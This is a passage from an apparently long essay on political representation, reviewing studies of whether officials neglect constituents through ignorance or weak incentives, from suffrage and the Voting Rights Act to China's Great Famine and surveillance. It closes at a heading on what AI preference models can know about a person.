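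The researchers randomized the order of the tasks. Politicians who distributed the tokens first gave better single estimates afterward, and this accounted for roughly two thirds of the improvement. Nobody had told them anything new about their town, so they must have known more than they could readily express, and the exercise made them think harder about it. This is encouraging, but a legislator deciding whether most of his district supports a bill needs something close to a single figure, and these politicians did worst when giving one. Right-leaning politicians still overestimated conservatism when they drew the whole distribution.

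Researchers disagree about why the errors lean to the right. Broockman and Skovron attribute the lean to who contacts politicians. In a 2008 survey, Republican citizens were 39% more likely than Democrats to say they had contacted the office of their member of the House of Representatives, and they were especially likely to contact fellow Republicans. In earlier periods, when the parties' supporters took part more equally, politicians did not show the same lean. But Dias and colleagues note that a later study by Jean-Benoit Pilet and others did not support this explanation, and that the same lean appears in countries with very different political systems. In their own experiment, politicians began by placing tokens close to their own views and then added too many conservatives. These two tendencies roughly cancelled out for politicians on the left but added up for those on the right. This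 account fits the data well, but it does not explain why politicians overestimate the number of conservatives.

All these studies treat survey answers as the truth about what people want, but stated preferences are only evidence of t, what fully informed people would choose. A politician who scored perfectly in these studies could still not know his constituents' circumstances, or an interest they had not yet expressed.

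### Giving legislators the figures

Butler and Nickerson, in *Can learning constituency opinion affect how legislators vote?*, tested whether accurate information changes legislators' decisions. In 2008 they surveyed 10,690 New Mexico residents about the governor's spending proposals for a special summer session, and sent district-level results to a randomly chosen half of the legislature. Legislators who received their district's results were much more likely to vote in line with local opinion. Because the recipients were chosen at random, this is strong evidence of a knowledge failure. However, the recipients also learned that somebody else had the results and could publish them, so their incentives may have changed too.

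Legislators who received the figures could have shared them with colleagues in the comparison group, and the experiment would then have understated the effect. Coppock (2014), in *Information Spillovers*, reanalysed the votes assuming that information travelled between legislators with similar politics, and concluded that the total effect was nearly twice as large as the original estimate.

This finding did not hold up when Coppock corrected it in 2017. Three colleagues trying to replicate the work had found a coding error that treated all legislators as equally close politically. In the corrected analysis, the best estimate of the direct effect of receiving the figures is a 25-point drop in votes for the bill, but the 95% confidence interval runs from a drop of 62.5 points to a rise of 17.5. The interval for the effect of information passed on by other legislators also includes zero, and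 Coppock concluded that the experiment was too small to detect such sharing. The error does not affect Butler and Nickerson's simpler comparison between the two random halves. But the votes of New Mexico's 112 legislators on one bill are a narrow basis for claims about legislators in general.

*Correcting Bias in Perceptions of Public Opinion Among American Elected Officials* (Kalla and Porter, 2021) reports a larger attempt that went much worse. Of the 2,346 state legislators offered data on their constituents' opinions, only 11% opened it, and those who did were no more accurate about their constituents than those who did not.

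The low opening rate is the more certain of these two results. Eleven per cent of 2,346 is about 258 people, and researchers can measure accuracy only among those who also agree to estimate opinion in their districts. A modest improvement could therefore have gone undetected.

The two experiments tested different things, which could explain why their results seem to contradict each other. Butler and Nickerson sent legislators a poll result about a decision they were about to make. Kalla and Porter gave legislators access to a collection of data that they had to open themselves and that was not tied to a particular vote. A busy legislator has an obvious reason to read the first and put off the second. Butler and Nickerson also measured votes, while Kalla and Porter measured beliefs, and a legislator could vote differently because of a poll and still misremember the percentages months later.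 Some legislators may also have preferred not to know, but we can't tell from an unopened message whether they were avoiding the information or lacked time.

Timing and delivery probably explain most of the difference, though nobody has tested this by offering the same legislators the same figures both ways. If so, a knowledge failure can persist even where accurate information is free and easy to find, because the guardian still has to read it, believe it and connect it to a decision.

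Contact from constituents does seem to influence legislators. Daniel Bergan and Richard Cole arranged for constituents to contact randomly chosen members of the Michigan legislature about a particular bill. According to the summary in Washington Monthly, this raised the probability that a member would support the bill by about 12 percentage points. A phone call from a voter is harder to ignore than a link to a dataset, but it is much worse evidence of what the district wants. The caller speaks only for herself and may belong to an organised campaign, so a legislator who responds to calls and ignores polls will move towards the views of the people who call most.

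In *Understanding and Reducing Biases in Elite Beliefs About the Electorate*, Pereira (2021) prompted Swiss legislators not to rely on whichever voters came to mind most easily, and their beliefs about the electorate became more accurate. As in the Canadian experiment, the improvement came from changing how politicians thought about their constituents. Such prompting takes little effort and may work where sending data fails, but it can only help guardians who already have roughly the right information. Members of Parliament who had never met a Virginian, for example, could not have corrected their view of the colonies by thinking about them more carefully.

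None of these methods would have helped the Senate in 1993 either. New Mexico's legislators could receive a report on the governor's spending plans because the plans were public and a pollster could write questions about them. But probably no pollster had thought to ask Americans about the design patent of the United Daughters of the Confederacy.

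## What changes when people can punish their guardians

The experiments that sent figures to legislators did little to make ignoring those figures riskier. To see what a sanction does, we need cases where guardians know about as much as before but the people they neglected gain a way to punish them. In the model, k rises and s² stays the same. Two cases in American history come close, the extension of the vote to women by 1920 and to most Black southerners after 1965. Researchers have created two more approximate cases by sending officials the same request and varying what the officials stood to lose.

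A vote can protect people by punishment or by selection. Punishment makes the current official treat people better because he expects to lose his seat otherwise. Selection replaces him with someone who would treat them well anyway. In the model, punishment raises k, while selection brings in a guardian with a smaller b. A guardian with b = 2 and k = 1 causes the same loss as one with b = 1 and no sanction, so their records would look alike. But when nobody is watching, the first does as he likes, while the second behaves as before.

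In his 1999 chapter *Electoral Accountability and the Control of Politicians*, James Fearon argued that elections are better understood as a way of choosing good politicians than as a way of punishing bad ones. On election day the incumbent's conduct is in the past, and a sensible voter asks who will do better next term. If all politicians were alike, she would lose nothing by voting out a lazy incumbent, so her threat to do so would be believable and might keep him working. Once politicians differ even slightly, she does better to pick whoever looks best, and she will keep an incumbent who shirked if the challenger looks worse. Her threat then deters shirking only to the extent that shirking is evidence of his character. Voters also see very little of what politicians do.

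Punishment and selection are compatible if politicians differ mainly in how strongly they are tempted to neglect voters. One who neglects them then shows that he has the trait they want to avoid, so removing him both punishes him and helps voters select better politicians.

Either way, elections protect whoever has the votes. In Maskin and Tirole's *The Politician and the Judge*, re-election lets the public screen and discipline officials, but it may also lead them to pander to public opinion and give too little weight to minorities' welfare. Dulany had warned that the colonies faced the same danger. So the useful evidence comes from cases where the neglected people themselves got the vote.

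### Votes for women and the deaths of children

Women gained the vote at different times in different American states, and Grant Miller (2008) used these differences to measure the effects of suffrage in *Women's Suffrage, Political Responsiveness, and Child Survival in American History*. The territory of Wyoming passed the first law in 1869. By 1920, when the Nineteenth Amendment gave women the vote nationally, 29 of the 48 states had already granted them at least a partial vote. Seven more approved the amendment, and the other twelve had to accept it.

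Miller compared each state with itself before and after its own suffrage law. He removed fixed differences between states, anything that affected the whole country in a given year, and the steady trend each state was already on. The estimates therefore measure a break in a state's trend when its women could vote. Those below come from Miller's online appendix, converted from logarithms to percentages. The last column compares states only with others in the same region in the same year.

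| Outcome | Change after suffrage (%) | Change within region (%) |
|---|---|---|
| Senators' votes for progressive bills | +26 | +25 |
| House members' votes for progressive bills | +1 | −2 |
| State spending on social services | +23 | +11 |
| City spending on charities, hospitals and corrections | +57 | +35 |
| Deaths of girls aged 10–14 | −14 | −8 |
| Deaths of boys aged 5–9 | −12 | −7 |
| Deaths from diphtheria | −21 | −21 |
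| Deaths from meningitis | −21 | −21 |

The two House figures are indistinguishable from zero. Senate votes shifted at once, and local public health spending rose suddenly. According to Miller, the money paid for door-to-door hygiene campaigns that taught families to boil milk and water and to wash their hands and food. Child mortality fell by 8–15%, or about 20,000 deaths a year nationwide. The entire fall came from infectious childhood diseases that better hygiene could prevent. Deaths from cancer, heart disease and suicide barely changed, so a general improvement in health or record-keeping is unlikely to explain the fall.

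Comparing within regions barely changes the Senate result but roughly halves the spending and age-group estimates. Some of the apparent effect may therefore come from other changes in the West and Midwest, where suffrage came early. The House result is also hard to explain by fear of the voters. House members face voters every two years and senators every six, so that fear should have moved the House at least as much as the Senate.

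New voters can inform legislators as well as threaten them, but legislators of the period probably already understood how much women cared about children's health. Women's organisations had been lobbying on the subject for decades, and the General Federation of Women's Clubs had a standing committee on public health. In 1912, eight years before the amendment, Congress set up a federal Children's Bureau to investigate child welfare. The Bureau also shows that organised women could win some reforms from politicians before they had the vote.

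Miller's appendix contains a better test of the information explanation, though he ran it for a different reason. In several states, campaigners forced a referendum on women's suffrage, or an attempt at a constitutional convention, and lost. Legislators had heard what women wanted, but women still could not vote them out. If hearing it were enough, failed campaigns should have worked nearly as well as successful ones. Spending and Senate votes showed no reliable change after the failed campaigns. Deaths among children aged 10 to 19 did fall by 4–7%, about half the effect of actual suffrage laws or a little less, but only one of those estimates is clearly distinguishable from chance. The campaigns may have done some good by themselves, but the estimates are too imprecise to show how much.

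The twelve states that had suffrage forced on them help test whether states gave women the vote because they were already turning towards child welfare. Miller found no significant difference between the effects of suffrage in those states and elsewhere. But for deaths at most ages, the margin of error on that comparison is about as large as the whole effect of suffrage, so he could easily have missed a real difference. More reassuringly, the year of a state's suffrage law was almost unrelated to its literacy, wages or mortality in 1900, or to the dates of its other reforms.

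The Sheppard-Towner Act of 1921 shows that the threat of punishment can work before anyone carries it out. The act gave the Children's Bureau more than $1 million a year for five years. Congress passed it just after all women got the vote and before anyone knew how they would use it. Miller cites the historian J. Stanley Lemons, who thought Congress acted mainly out of "fear of being punished at the polls". The fear may have been exaggerated, since women at first voted at roughly half the rate of men. Morgan-Collins (2018) notes that politicians catered to women's preferences after suffrage but later reversed some of the gains. That is what we would expect if politicians had overestimated the threat and then corrected their estimate.

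### Old senators and new ones

Miller's figures for the Senate combine senators who were in office when women got the vote with those elected afterwards. If only the newly elected senators voted differently, suffrage selected better guardians without changing how existing ones behaved. Kose, Kuka and Shenhav (2018), in *Women's Suffrage and Children's Education*, separated the groups by following senators who served both before and after suffrage in their state. After suffrage, these senators voted against progressive bills less often and abstained more. Newly elected senators accounted for the rise in votes in favour.

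Both mechanisms operated, and they produced different behaviour. The abstentions are the best evidence of punishment in this literature, because the same man with the same convictions changed what he did when his electorate changed. They also count against the idea that sitting senators had learned from their new constituents, because a senator persuaded that a health bill was good would presumably have voted for it. A senator who still disliked the bill, or whose old supporters did, but who no longer wanted to be seen opposing it, would abstain. Kose and colleagues do not prove that this was the motive, but it fits the abstentions better than a change of mind does.

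Most of the increase in support, though, seems to have come from selection, as one would expect from Fearon's argument. Selection can also work without any change in who may vote. In *Increases In Women's Political Representation Associated With Reductions In Child Mortality*, Hessel, González Jaramillo and colleagues (2020) studied 3,167 Brazilian municipalities between 2000 and 2015 and found that deaths of children under five fell where voters elected a woman as mayor. Places that elect women may also be changing in other ways, which this kind of comparison cannot fully account for. Kose and colleagues also cite work finding that women elected to local office in the United States made little difference to spending.

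Their main subject was schooling, and their findings bear on virtual representation. City spending on schools rose by about 14% within five years of suffrage. In the South, literacy tests, poll taxes and fear of reprisal kept most Black women from voting, so the new voters were overwhelmingly white. Even so, Black children who spent their whole childhood under women's suffrage gained about 0.9 years of education, in a group that had averaged 5.2 years.

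One explanation is that white mothers' votes enlarged a budget from which Black schools drew a customary share. Dulany would have recognised the mechanism, since voters could not easily help themselves without helping people who could not vote. But other people set that share, and when local education spending in the South grew by 10%, spending on white schools grew by 10% and on Black schools by only 5–6%. The extra schooling also did not raise Black southerners' earnings.

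### After the literacy tests

The Voting Rights Act of 1965 ended the literacy tests in seven of the eleven southern states. Just before the Act, fewer than 8% of Black citizens in Mississippi had registered to vote. By 1967 the rate was above 50% in every southern state, according to Picker (2012), who summarised the research for the National Bureau of Economic Research. In *Valuing the Vote*, Cascio and Washington (2014) studied whether public money shifted toward the new voters.

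Cascio and Washington looked at the money that state governments passed to counties over a twenty-year period. State budgets were changing anyway, so they compared how funding changed after 1965 in heavily Black counties and in mostly white ones, which removes changes that affected a whole state. Heavily Black counties might still have been gaining for other reasons, such as being poorer, so they also made the same comparison in southern states that had no literacy test to abolish.

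Invented numbers can illustrate this "triple difference". Suppose that aid in a state with a literacy test rose by 40% in heavily Black counties and by 25% in the others, a gap of 15 percentage points. In a state without a test, the gap was 5 points. Those 5 points are the estimated effect of everything else that favoured heavily Black counties across the South, and the remaining 10 are the estimated effect of ending the test.

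Where literacy tests had ended, turnout and state transfers both rose more in counties with larger Black populations. In the working-paper version, Cascio and Washington estimated an elasticity of roughly one, meaning that a county whose turnout rose by 10% received about 10% more from the state. They used turnout in presidential elections because it was the closest available measure of how many people could actually vote.

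Ignorance is a weak explanation for what state governments did before 1965, because Southern legislatures knew they had given Black schools less than white ones for decades. The design also deals well with the possibility that reform came before the vote, as long as nothing else was pushing money towards Black counties specifically in the literacy-test states. The main complication is that the Act also brought federal supervision of elections to most of the same places, so some officials may have been responding to pressure from Washington as well as to their new voters.

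Selection is harder to rule out. Over twenty years, new voters had time to elect new people, and a county's share of the budget looks the same whether an old legislator is courting Black voters or a new one agrees with them. The figures also don't show how counties spent the money. A county government could receive state money because of its Black population and spend much of it on white residents, and the split in southern school spending after women's suffrage shows that this is a serious possibility. Even so, the study establishes that state politicians moved money when the electorate changed, roughly in proportion to the change.

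### The same letter at different prices

An experiment can hold the guardian, the request and the need constant. In November 2010 David Broockman emailed all 6,928 American state legislators under the name Tyrone Washington, which he chose because most readers would take the sender to be Black. The email said that Washington had lost his job and could not find out how to claim unemployment benefits. A random half of the emails said he lived in a city in the legislator's district, and the rest said he lived in a well-known city elsewhere in the state.

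In *Black Politicians Are More Intrinsically Motivated to Advance Blacks' Interests* (2013), Broockman reports that legislators answered 55.5% of emails from their own district and 28.9% of emails from a distant city, after he excluded addresses that bounced and some other problem cases. Ignorance cannot explain the difference, because both groups read the same question about unemployment benefits, a state programme with the same answer in either city. Selection cannot explain it either, because the emails were assigned at random. The obvious difference is that a man in a distant city cannot vote against the legislator.

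However, some of the drop may have come from legislators who thought that Tyrone's own representative should help him. A few of those who replied to the distant emails sent a copy to the colleague who represented that city, which is evidence that some thought this way. Broockman had to exclude 713 legislators who might have heard about the emails from others. Because some legislators may have been leaving the request to a colleague, the 27-point gap is an upper limit on what fear of losing votes contributed. The 28.9% who replied anyway had almost nothing to gain, so a fair number of guardians will do a small favour without being rewarded for it.

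Broockman's main interest was in who those people were. A Black legislator had told him that he answered every letter from a Black person outside his district and that his white colleagues did not. The reply rates, worked out from Broockman's simplest comparison, partly bear him out:

| Legislators | From own district (%) | From a distant city (%) | Drop (points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Not Black | 56.1 | 28.6 | 27.5 |
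| Black | 46.4 | 31.7 | 14.7 |

Black legislators' replies depended much less on whether the sender could vote for them. Broockman concludes that they care more about Black citizens for those citizens' own sake. He connects this to the old idea of virtual representation, since they were looking after people who had not elected them. But much of the difference in the table arises because Black legislators answered their own constituents less often than other legislators did. Their reply rate to people outside their districts was only three points higher. Broockman therefore also compared 717 legislators from similar districts, of whom 339 were Black. In that group, Black and non-Black legislators answered their own constituents at similar rates, but non-Black legislators' reply rate dropped much more when the sender lived elsewhere.

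That is stronger evidence, but Broockman had too few Black legislators to send a matching set of emails from a white sender. We therefore can't be sure whether they were responding to Tyrone's race or were more willing to help anyone out of work. If Broockman is right, choosing a guardian who shares people's background can protect them even when they can't punish that guardian, though Whately's members of Parliament had no such tie to Virginia.

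People can also punish officials without elections. Chen, Pan and Xu (2016), in *Sources of Authoritarian Responsiveness*, ran a similar test in China, where citizens cannot vote out a county government but can protest or complain to higher officials. They posted a request on the official web forums of 2,103 counties. In it, a man wrote that he and his wife had lost their jobs and were supporting his sick mother and a son at school, and that the local committee had refused them Dibao, a minimum-income payment. Some counties received only this request, while others received it with one of three additions: a hint of collective action, a warning that he would "report it to upper-level government officials", or a statement that he was a loyal, long-standing member of the Communist Party.

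Counties answered 32% of the plain requests. Hinting at collective action raised this by 10 percentage points, and threatening to complain raised it by 8. Expressing party loyalty raised it by 4, which could be chance. In the collective threat, the writer said that he and people around him would "figure out what we can do together". This was so mild that most people who commented on the wording beforehand expected it to have no effect.

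The protest threat also gave officials information about need, because it mentioned that other people nearby were in difficulty and could not get Dibao either. A conscientious official might reply sooner on learning that the problem was bigger than one family, without thinking about protest. The threat to complain added nothing about anyone's need, so it is a cleaner test of a sanction, and its effect was nearly as large. But it may still have signalled that the writer was unusually determined, and its effect was close enough to the loyalty claim's that chance could explain the difference. Chen and colleagues counted replies, so nobody knows whether a real applicant would have got the money.

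The threat of a complaint depends on the interests of higher officials. County officials fear complaints because their superiors judge them, and the superiors welcome complaints because they cannot easily see what happens in the counties. Dibao is a national policy, so the superiors presumably want counties to run it properly. A citizen complaining about something those superiors had ordered would have much less leverage. Collective action does not need a sympathetic superior, although officials may fear it partly because unrest would damage their careers.

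The two threats differed in their effect on who could see the answer. Of the replies to the plain request, 66% were open to anyone visiting the forum. After the hint of collective action, the figure was 76%. The threat to complain made a reply more likely, but only 64% of those replies were public, no more than for the plain request. Chen and colleagues suggest that an official who expects trouble from a group wants to reassure all of its members at once, while one who fears a report to his superiors wants to settle the matter before the bad news spreads.

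## How conflicting interests produce ignorance, and when better knowledge does harm

When a Chinese county official settles a complaint so that his superiors never hear of it, he protects himself but leaves them knowing less about his county. The threat of punishment that makes him help one family also gives him a reason to hide how many others need help. How much a guardian knows therefore depends partly on his own interests and those of the people who report to him. When a guardian's interests conflict sharply enough with those of the people he is supposed to protect, learning more can lead him to do them more harm.

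### What a guardian bothers to find out

Finding out what people want takes time and money, and a guardian who faces no sanction for his mistakes has less reason to spend either. Take the earlier model's ignorant guardian with a serious conflict of interest (s² = 4, b = 2), and suppose he could learn t exactly by sending out a commission of inquiry, at a cost of 6 in the same units as his losses. With no sanction, ignorance adds 4 to his losses, so he doesn't send the commission, and the represented lose 8. With a sanction of k = 1, ignorance adds 8, so he sends it, and their loss falls to 1.

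The same sanction saved people only 3 when the guardian's knowledge was fixed. Here it saves them 7, and the extra 4 comes from his decision to learn. A well-wisher who sent him a free report would also save people 4, and would conclude from the better tax that ignorance had been the problem. That would be right for this year's tax, but if t changed the next year, the guardian would be ignorant again because he would still have no reason to inquire.

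Even this guardian has some use for the truth, because he wants to set the tax a fixed amount above what people would choose. A ruler who only wants as much grain as possible has no reason to find out whether villagers are hungry until their hunger threatens something he cares about. The threat of a sanction doesn't guarantee effort either. Some elected legislators, who can be voted out, didn't open free data about their constituents.

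### Reports that nobody could trust

By the late 1950s the Chinese government controlled how people grew, distributed and ate food. It had banned private stores and trade and stopped peasants from moving elsewhere, so only the government could help them after a bad harvest. In 1958 it began the Great Leap Forward, a campaign of rapid industrialisation that drew labour and land away from farming. The famine that followed killed between 16.5 and 45 million people, more than any other in history, according to estimates collected in *The Institutional Causes of China’s Great Famine, 1959-1961* (Meng, Qian and Yared, 2015).

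Amartya Sen argues in *Freedom Favors Development* (1996) that democracy prevents famines in two ways. It gives rulers an incentive to act, because kings, ministers and generals never starve in a famine and suffer for letting others starve only when they face elections, opposition parties and open criticism. It also gives them information, because a free press reports the early effects of a drought or flood, including facts that embarrass the government. China had neither protection during its famine. With no newspaper or rival party putting pressure on it, the government kept to much the same policies for three years. It also believed its own propaganda and the reports of local officials competing for credit in Beijing. As the famine approached its peak, the authorities thought they had 100 million tonnes more grain than they did.

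In 1962 Mao Zedong told a gathering of 7,000 officials, "Without democracy, you have no understanding of what is happening down below". Sen points out that Mao was defending only the informational role of democracy and ignored its incentive role. Admitting ignorance is convenient for a guardian because it implies that he meant well and needs better reports, whereas admitting a lack of incentive implies that somebody else ought to be able to remove him. After the famine, the government's own campaigns blamed the weather and corrupt local officials.

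But those officials misreported because of how the government used accurate reports. Beijing aimed to take all the grain that rural people did not need for food and seed, so a village that honestly reported a good harvest lost its surplus. Meng and colleagues describe both under-reporting and over-reporting. Local leaders had often under-reported harvests to keep grain for themselves or their peasants, and to lower what Beijing would expect the next year. They over-reported when they felt pressure to meet a target or wanted promotion.

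The government's system of collecting grain relied less on these reports. It set each region's quota in advance, based on past harvests it had already verified. Verification often took more than a year, so in practice the quotas reflected harvests from two or more years before. Local leaders could not reduce a quota by claiming poverty after the harvest. Meng and colleagues argue that this was an advantage because it limited the gains from lying, but it also meant that the quota stayed the same when the harvest really failed.

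Their worked example has two farming regions and a city that grows nothing, each of which needs 100 tons of food a year. In a normal year, region A harvests 250 tons and region B 170. One year in five, both harvests fall by 20%, to 200 and 136 tons. The government calculates that the average harvest would give each of the three about 134 tons, so it takes 106 tons from A and 29 from B every year. In a bad year this leaves A with 94 tons, B with 107 and the city with 134. People go hungry in A, the most fertile region, although the 336 tons harvested that year would have given each of the three 112.

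In the real famine, too, death rates were higher in provinces that produced more food per person, a pattern that appeared only in the famine years. In 1959 the countryside kept an average of about 2,329 calories per person per day after the government had taken its share, almost three times the 804 that Meng and colleagues estimate people needed to stay alive. A national shortage cannot explain these facts, but quotas that ignored the current harvest can. By a rough calculation, those quotas account for 32–43% of the deaths.

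The calculation behind that figure compares what happened with a system that took less grain from regions whose harvests disappointed, so it assumes that a government with accurate figures would have left the grain in the villages. That would have meant less for the cities, which the government was committed to feeding, and perhaps less to export in exchange for industrial equipment. The figure therefore can't be read as the share of deaths due to a knowledge failure. Some of the delay in gathering harvest figures was unintended, caused by bad roads and too few officials. But in 1958 the government had also sent many able bureaucrats to re-education after a political purge, which left fewer statisticians to estimate the 1959 harvest.

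Accurate information reached the top. Peng Dehuai, the defence minister, raised the possibility of famine at a meeting of leaders at Lushan in July 1959, months before that autumn's grain collection. Many of his colleagues did not believe that harvests had fallen or that more people were dying. If these things were true, they argued, the cause was weak enforcement of the collective system. They could therefore treat evidence against the policy as a reason for more of it. They may have been sincere, and Meng and colleagues allow that party leaders could have been genuinely over-optimistic. But people who have staked their authority on a policy find it much easier to accept explanations of its failure that don't blame the policy. Mill's well-meaning Parliament was a milder case of this in its view of strikes.

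The leaders also had an honest reason for doubt. Officials had understated harvests for years, and the government had campaigned against the practice, so a report of low production in 1959 looked like another understatement. Whately had discounted the colonists' pleas of poverty on similar grounds. If a guardian takes whatever people admit to having, they learn to understate it, and he then cannot tell when they really have little.

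Sen claims that no substantial famine has occurred in a democracy with a relatively free press, and he supports this by comparing countries and periods. The Bengal famine of 1943 killed 2 to 3 million people under British rule, while independent India has had serious crop failures but no substantial famine. In the early 1980s, food production fell by 17% in Botswana and by 38% in Zimbabwe, and neither had a famine, but Sudan and Ethiopia did after falls of 11 or 12%. We can't tell from these comparisons whether the press or the elections prevented famine, because the countries that escaped had both. Plümper and Neumayer (2007), in *Famine mortality, rational political inactivity, and international food aid*, report critics' objections that some democracies have suffered famine deaths and that Sen's claim does not explain when autocracies prevent them. Plümper and Neumayer themselves argue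 that inaction can be politically rational for a government that wants to maximise its support.

In Sen's account, a famine rarely affects more than 5% of a population, and at most 10%, so the victims have too few votes to remove a government by themselves. They depend on outrage among people who are in no danger of starving, and those people have to hear about the famine first. A newspaper report lets both the minister and the voters who can punish him learn about the hunger. Much of its protective effect may come from reaching those voters. If so, sending the minister the same facts in a confidential memo would protect the victims much less.

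### When ignorance protects people

The villagers who hid grain from the government protected themselves by keeping it ignorant. Suppose, similarly, that a guardian sells a licence that costs him nothing to issue. One person would pay at most 6 for it and another at most 10. If the guardian cannot tell them apart, he has to charge both the same price. At 10 he sells one licence and collects 10, while at 6 he sells two and collects 12. He therefore charges 6, and the second person keeps the extra 4 she would have paid.

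If he can tell them apart, he charges 6 and 10, collects 16 and leaves them no gain. Both people get a licence either way, so his knowledge only moves 4 from the second person to him. Economists call the 4 an information rent, meaning a gain that one person gets because another is ignorant.

In the tax model, better knowledge always helped people, because the guardian's errors hurt him as well as them. The licence seller's interests, however, are directly opposed to his customers'. He wants to charge each person as much as she will pay, and only his uncertainty about that amount stopped him.

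The same knowledge can do good if the guardian faces a sanction. Suppose the two people could dismiss any guardian who took more than 12 in total. He could then use his knowledge to divide the 12 according to their means, charging the poorer person 4.5 and the richer one 7.5. The poorer person would keep 1.5 instead of nothing. The richer one would keep 2.5 and would still prefer the ignorant guardian, who left her 4. Even a well-behaved guardian's knowledge can therefore hurt some of the people he represents.

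A guardian with partial knowledge of people may also serve them better than an ignorant one. *The Limits of Price Discrimination* (Bergemann, Brooks and Morris, 2013) works out every effect that a monopolist's extra information could have on his customers. Its method of sorting customers to their greatest advantage can be applied to a larger version of the licence example, in which four people would pay at most 6 and eight would pay at most 10.

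An ignorant guardian now charges 10, because selling to the eight brings in 80 and selling to all twelve at 6 brings in only 72, so the four go without. Then someone sorts the twelve into two groups and tells the guardian only which group each person is in. The first group contains the four and six of the eight. Charging this group 6 or 10 brings in 60 either way, so he is willing to charge 6. (If it contained only five of the eight, he would strictly prefer to charge 6.) The other two people form the second group and pay 10.

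| What the guardian knows | Charges | He collects | The twelve keep |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing about individuals | 10 to all, and four refuse | 80 | 0 |
| Which group each person is in | 6 to ten people, 10 to two | 80 | 24 |
| What each person would pay | 6 to four people, 10 to eight | 104 | 0 |

Sorting people into groups gives the four their licences and saves six others 4 each, and the guardian collects the same as before. Bergemann and colleagues prove that information can produce any division of the gains in which customers do not lose by buying, the seller makes at least what he would with a single price, and the total does not exceed what the goods are worth to the buyers. The seller never does worse by knowing more, because he can ignore what he knows, but his customers may do better or worse.

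The outcome for customers therefore depends heavily on who sorts them into groups. The guardian would choose the grouping in the last row of the table. Bergemann and colleagues observe that an internet company with detailed data on its users has an incentive to sell as much of it as possible if it sells to producers. A company that wanted to help buyers would release only the kind of grouping that makes a low price worthwhile for the seller. Even then, its users would have a reason to lie to it. In the example, eight people value the licence at 10, but six of them pay 6 and two pay 10, so each would do better to pretend that 6 was her limit. The same temptation may also affect what people tell an AI system that represents them.

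### Arrests in place of benefits

Governments can also use knowledge of their citizens to repress them. Xu (2020), in *To Repress or to Co-opt?*, argues that a dictator who fears protest wants above all to find the radicals who would organise it. Citizens hide their opinions from him, so he can't tell the radicals from the moderates who might join them, and he buys off the moderates with benefits open to everyone, such as welfare payments. If surveillance lets him identify the radicals, it is cheaper to arrest them, and he has less reason to pay everyone else, including the moderates, who had been gaining from his ignorance as the second licence buyer did.

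Xu tested this on China's Golden Shield Project, a police surveillance system that the Ministry of Public Security proposed in 1998. Its first phase linked databases of residents, tracked people through their identity cards at hotels, internet cafés and stations, and monitored online forums. About 40 prefectures (the tier of government above the county) had finished it by 2005, and about 280 finished later. Xu compared how county budgets changed in the two groups. Counties in the early prefectures spent 3.6% to 11.6% more on police, prosecutors and courts, depending on the method. Their welfare spending grew by about 31 million yuan less per county than elsewhere, and their spending on agriculture also grew more slowly.

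The early finishers may have been places whose officials already cared more about policing. Xu's lowest estimate comes from a method that adjusts for each county's earlier security spending. Another method, which weights the comparison counties so that their past spending matches, gives 6.9%. Budget pressure alone does not explain the pattern either, because social spending fell short by about 60% more than security spending rose. But the data end in 2007, two years after the first phase, which is a short time to judge a change of strategy.

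For the second phase, which added street cameras, Xu counted political prisoners. Counties that piloted the cameras detained about 0.1 more activists a year than other counties, compared with an average of 0.13 per county. His evidence that surveillance reduced benefits is weaker than his evidence that it increased repression. Pilot counties had 2.4% fewer hospital beds than they otherwise would have, and lower grain production, but the numbers of welfare centres and school pupils did not change detectably. Harvests are also a very indirect measure of what a government concedes to its citizens.

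Surveillance can also weaken the sanction. Xu recounts that in 2004 Hugo Chávez's government in Venezuela identified several million voters who had tried to remove him from office, and circulated their names through the bureaucracy in an easy-to-use computer program. After the list came out, listed voters' earnings fell by 5% and their employment rate by 1.3 percentage points. In the model's terms, the government used its information about voters to reduce k, by making them worse off if they used their power to punish it. The secret ballot prevents this by keeping officials permanently ignorant of how each person voted. Surveillance may similarly weaken the hint of collective action that made Chinese counties answer more requests for welfare, since a threat to organise is less effective once the police can find the organisers.

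Informed rulers can also serve people better. Several scholars whom Xu cites argue that authoritarian governments use elections, the media and the internet to learn about grievances and to check on local officials. Xu concedes that the Chinese government may adjust policy in this way, and that he cannot rule out a shift towards benefits for particular individuals, which might not show up in general welfare budgets. The New Mexico legislators who received poll results moved towards local opinion. In 1961, once the Chinese government had accepted what was happening, it finally ended the famine by sending large amounts of grain to the countryside and importing more.

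The size of the harvest shows why both sides are partly right. In a good year, accurate figures would have let the government take more from the villages. In a bad year, they could have saved millions of lives if the government had acted on them, since it did not want to starve the peasants who were its main supporters. Better knowledge is likely to help people when their guardian learns of a disaster that he also wants to avoid, and to hurt them when he learns how much more he can take or who would resist.

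### Telling the two failures apart

The famine and the licence example suggest some additions to the basic test of asking whether a fully informed guardian would decide differently.

One way to tell whether a guardian's ignorance is innocent is to watch him for longer. If his decisions improve after a single report and then get worse as the report goes out of date, his incentives keep making him ignorant again. If he sets up his own means of finding out, the ignorance was probably innocent. His spending on information is also evidence. The Chinese government lost statisticians to a purge in the 1950s and built databases of potential troublemakers some forty years later. The circumstances were very different, but both decisions are what one would expect of rulers who fear revolt more than inaccurate statistics.

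A guardian's standards of proof are also evidence of whether his interests are causing his ignorance. A guardian who merely lacks information should find good and bad news about equally easy to believe. China's leaders accepted figures that overstated the grain supply by 100 million tonnes and doubted a defence minister who warned of famine. Their experience of under-reporting justified some of that doubt, but not so much trust in the high figures, because they also knew that ambitious officials exaggerated. Punishing people who bring unwelcome reports also suggests that a guardian's interests are keeping him ignorant, since it guarantees that he will receive fewer such reports.

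Whether a guardian's better knowledge helps or harms people depends on which decisions it changes. Xu's study compared two predictions. If surveillance mainly informed policy, welfare spending should rise in places where unrest was likely, and if it mainly served control, arrests should rise and welfare should lag. Similarly, when a company learns more about its customers, one can check whether they get products that suit them better at the same price or the same products at a higher price. Often the fit will improve and the price will rise, and then whether customers benefit depends on the size of each change.

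A reform can also change what a guardian stands to lose without changing what he knows, as women's suffrage did for sitting senators. If he behaves better as soon as people can punish him, he already knew enough to do so. If his behavior doesn't change, he may be ignorant or he may not believe he will be punished, so we learn less from a failed sanction than from a successful one.

Finally, people's own behaviour is a clue, because they tend to hide facts from a guardian who would use them against them, as villagers did with their grain and citizens do with their politics. But concealment doesn't prove that the guardian is bad, since anyone who wants to pay less tax has a reason to plead poverty, even to a fair collector. It helps to compare what people tell the guardian with a record that neither side had a reason to falsify. Meng and colleagues did this for the famine by using the 1990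 census to count how many people born in the famine years were still alive in each county.

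## What AI preference models can and cannot know about a person

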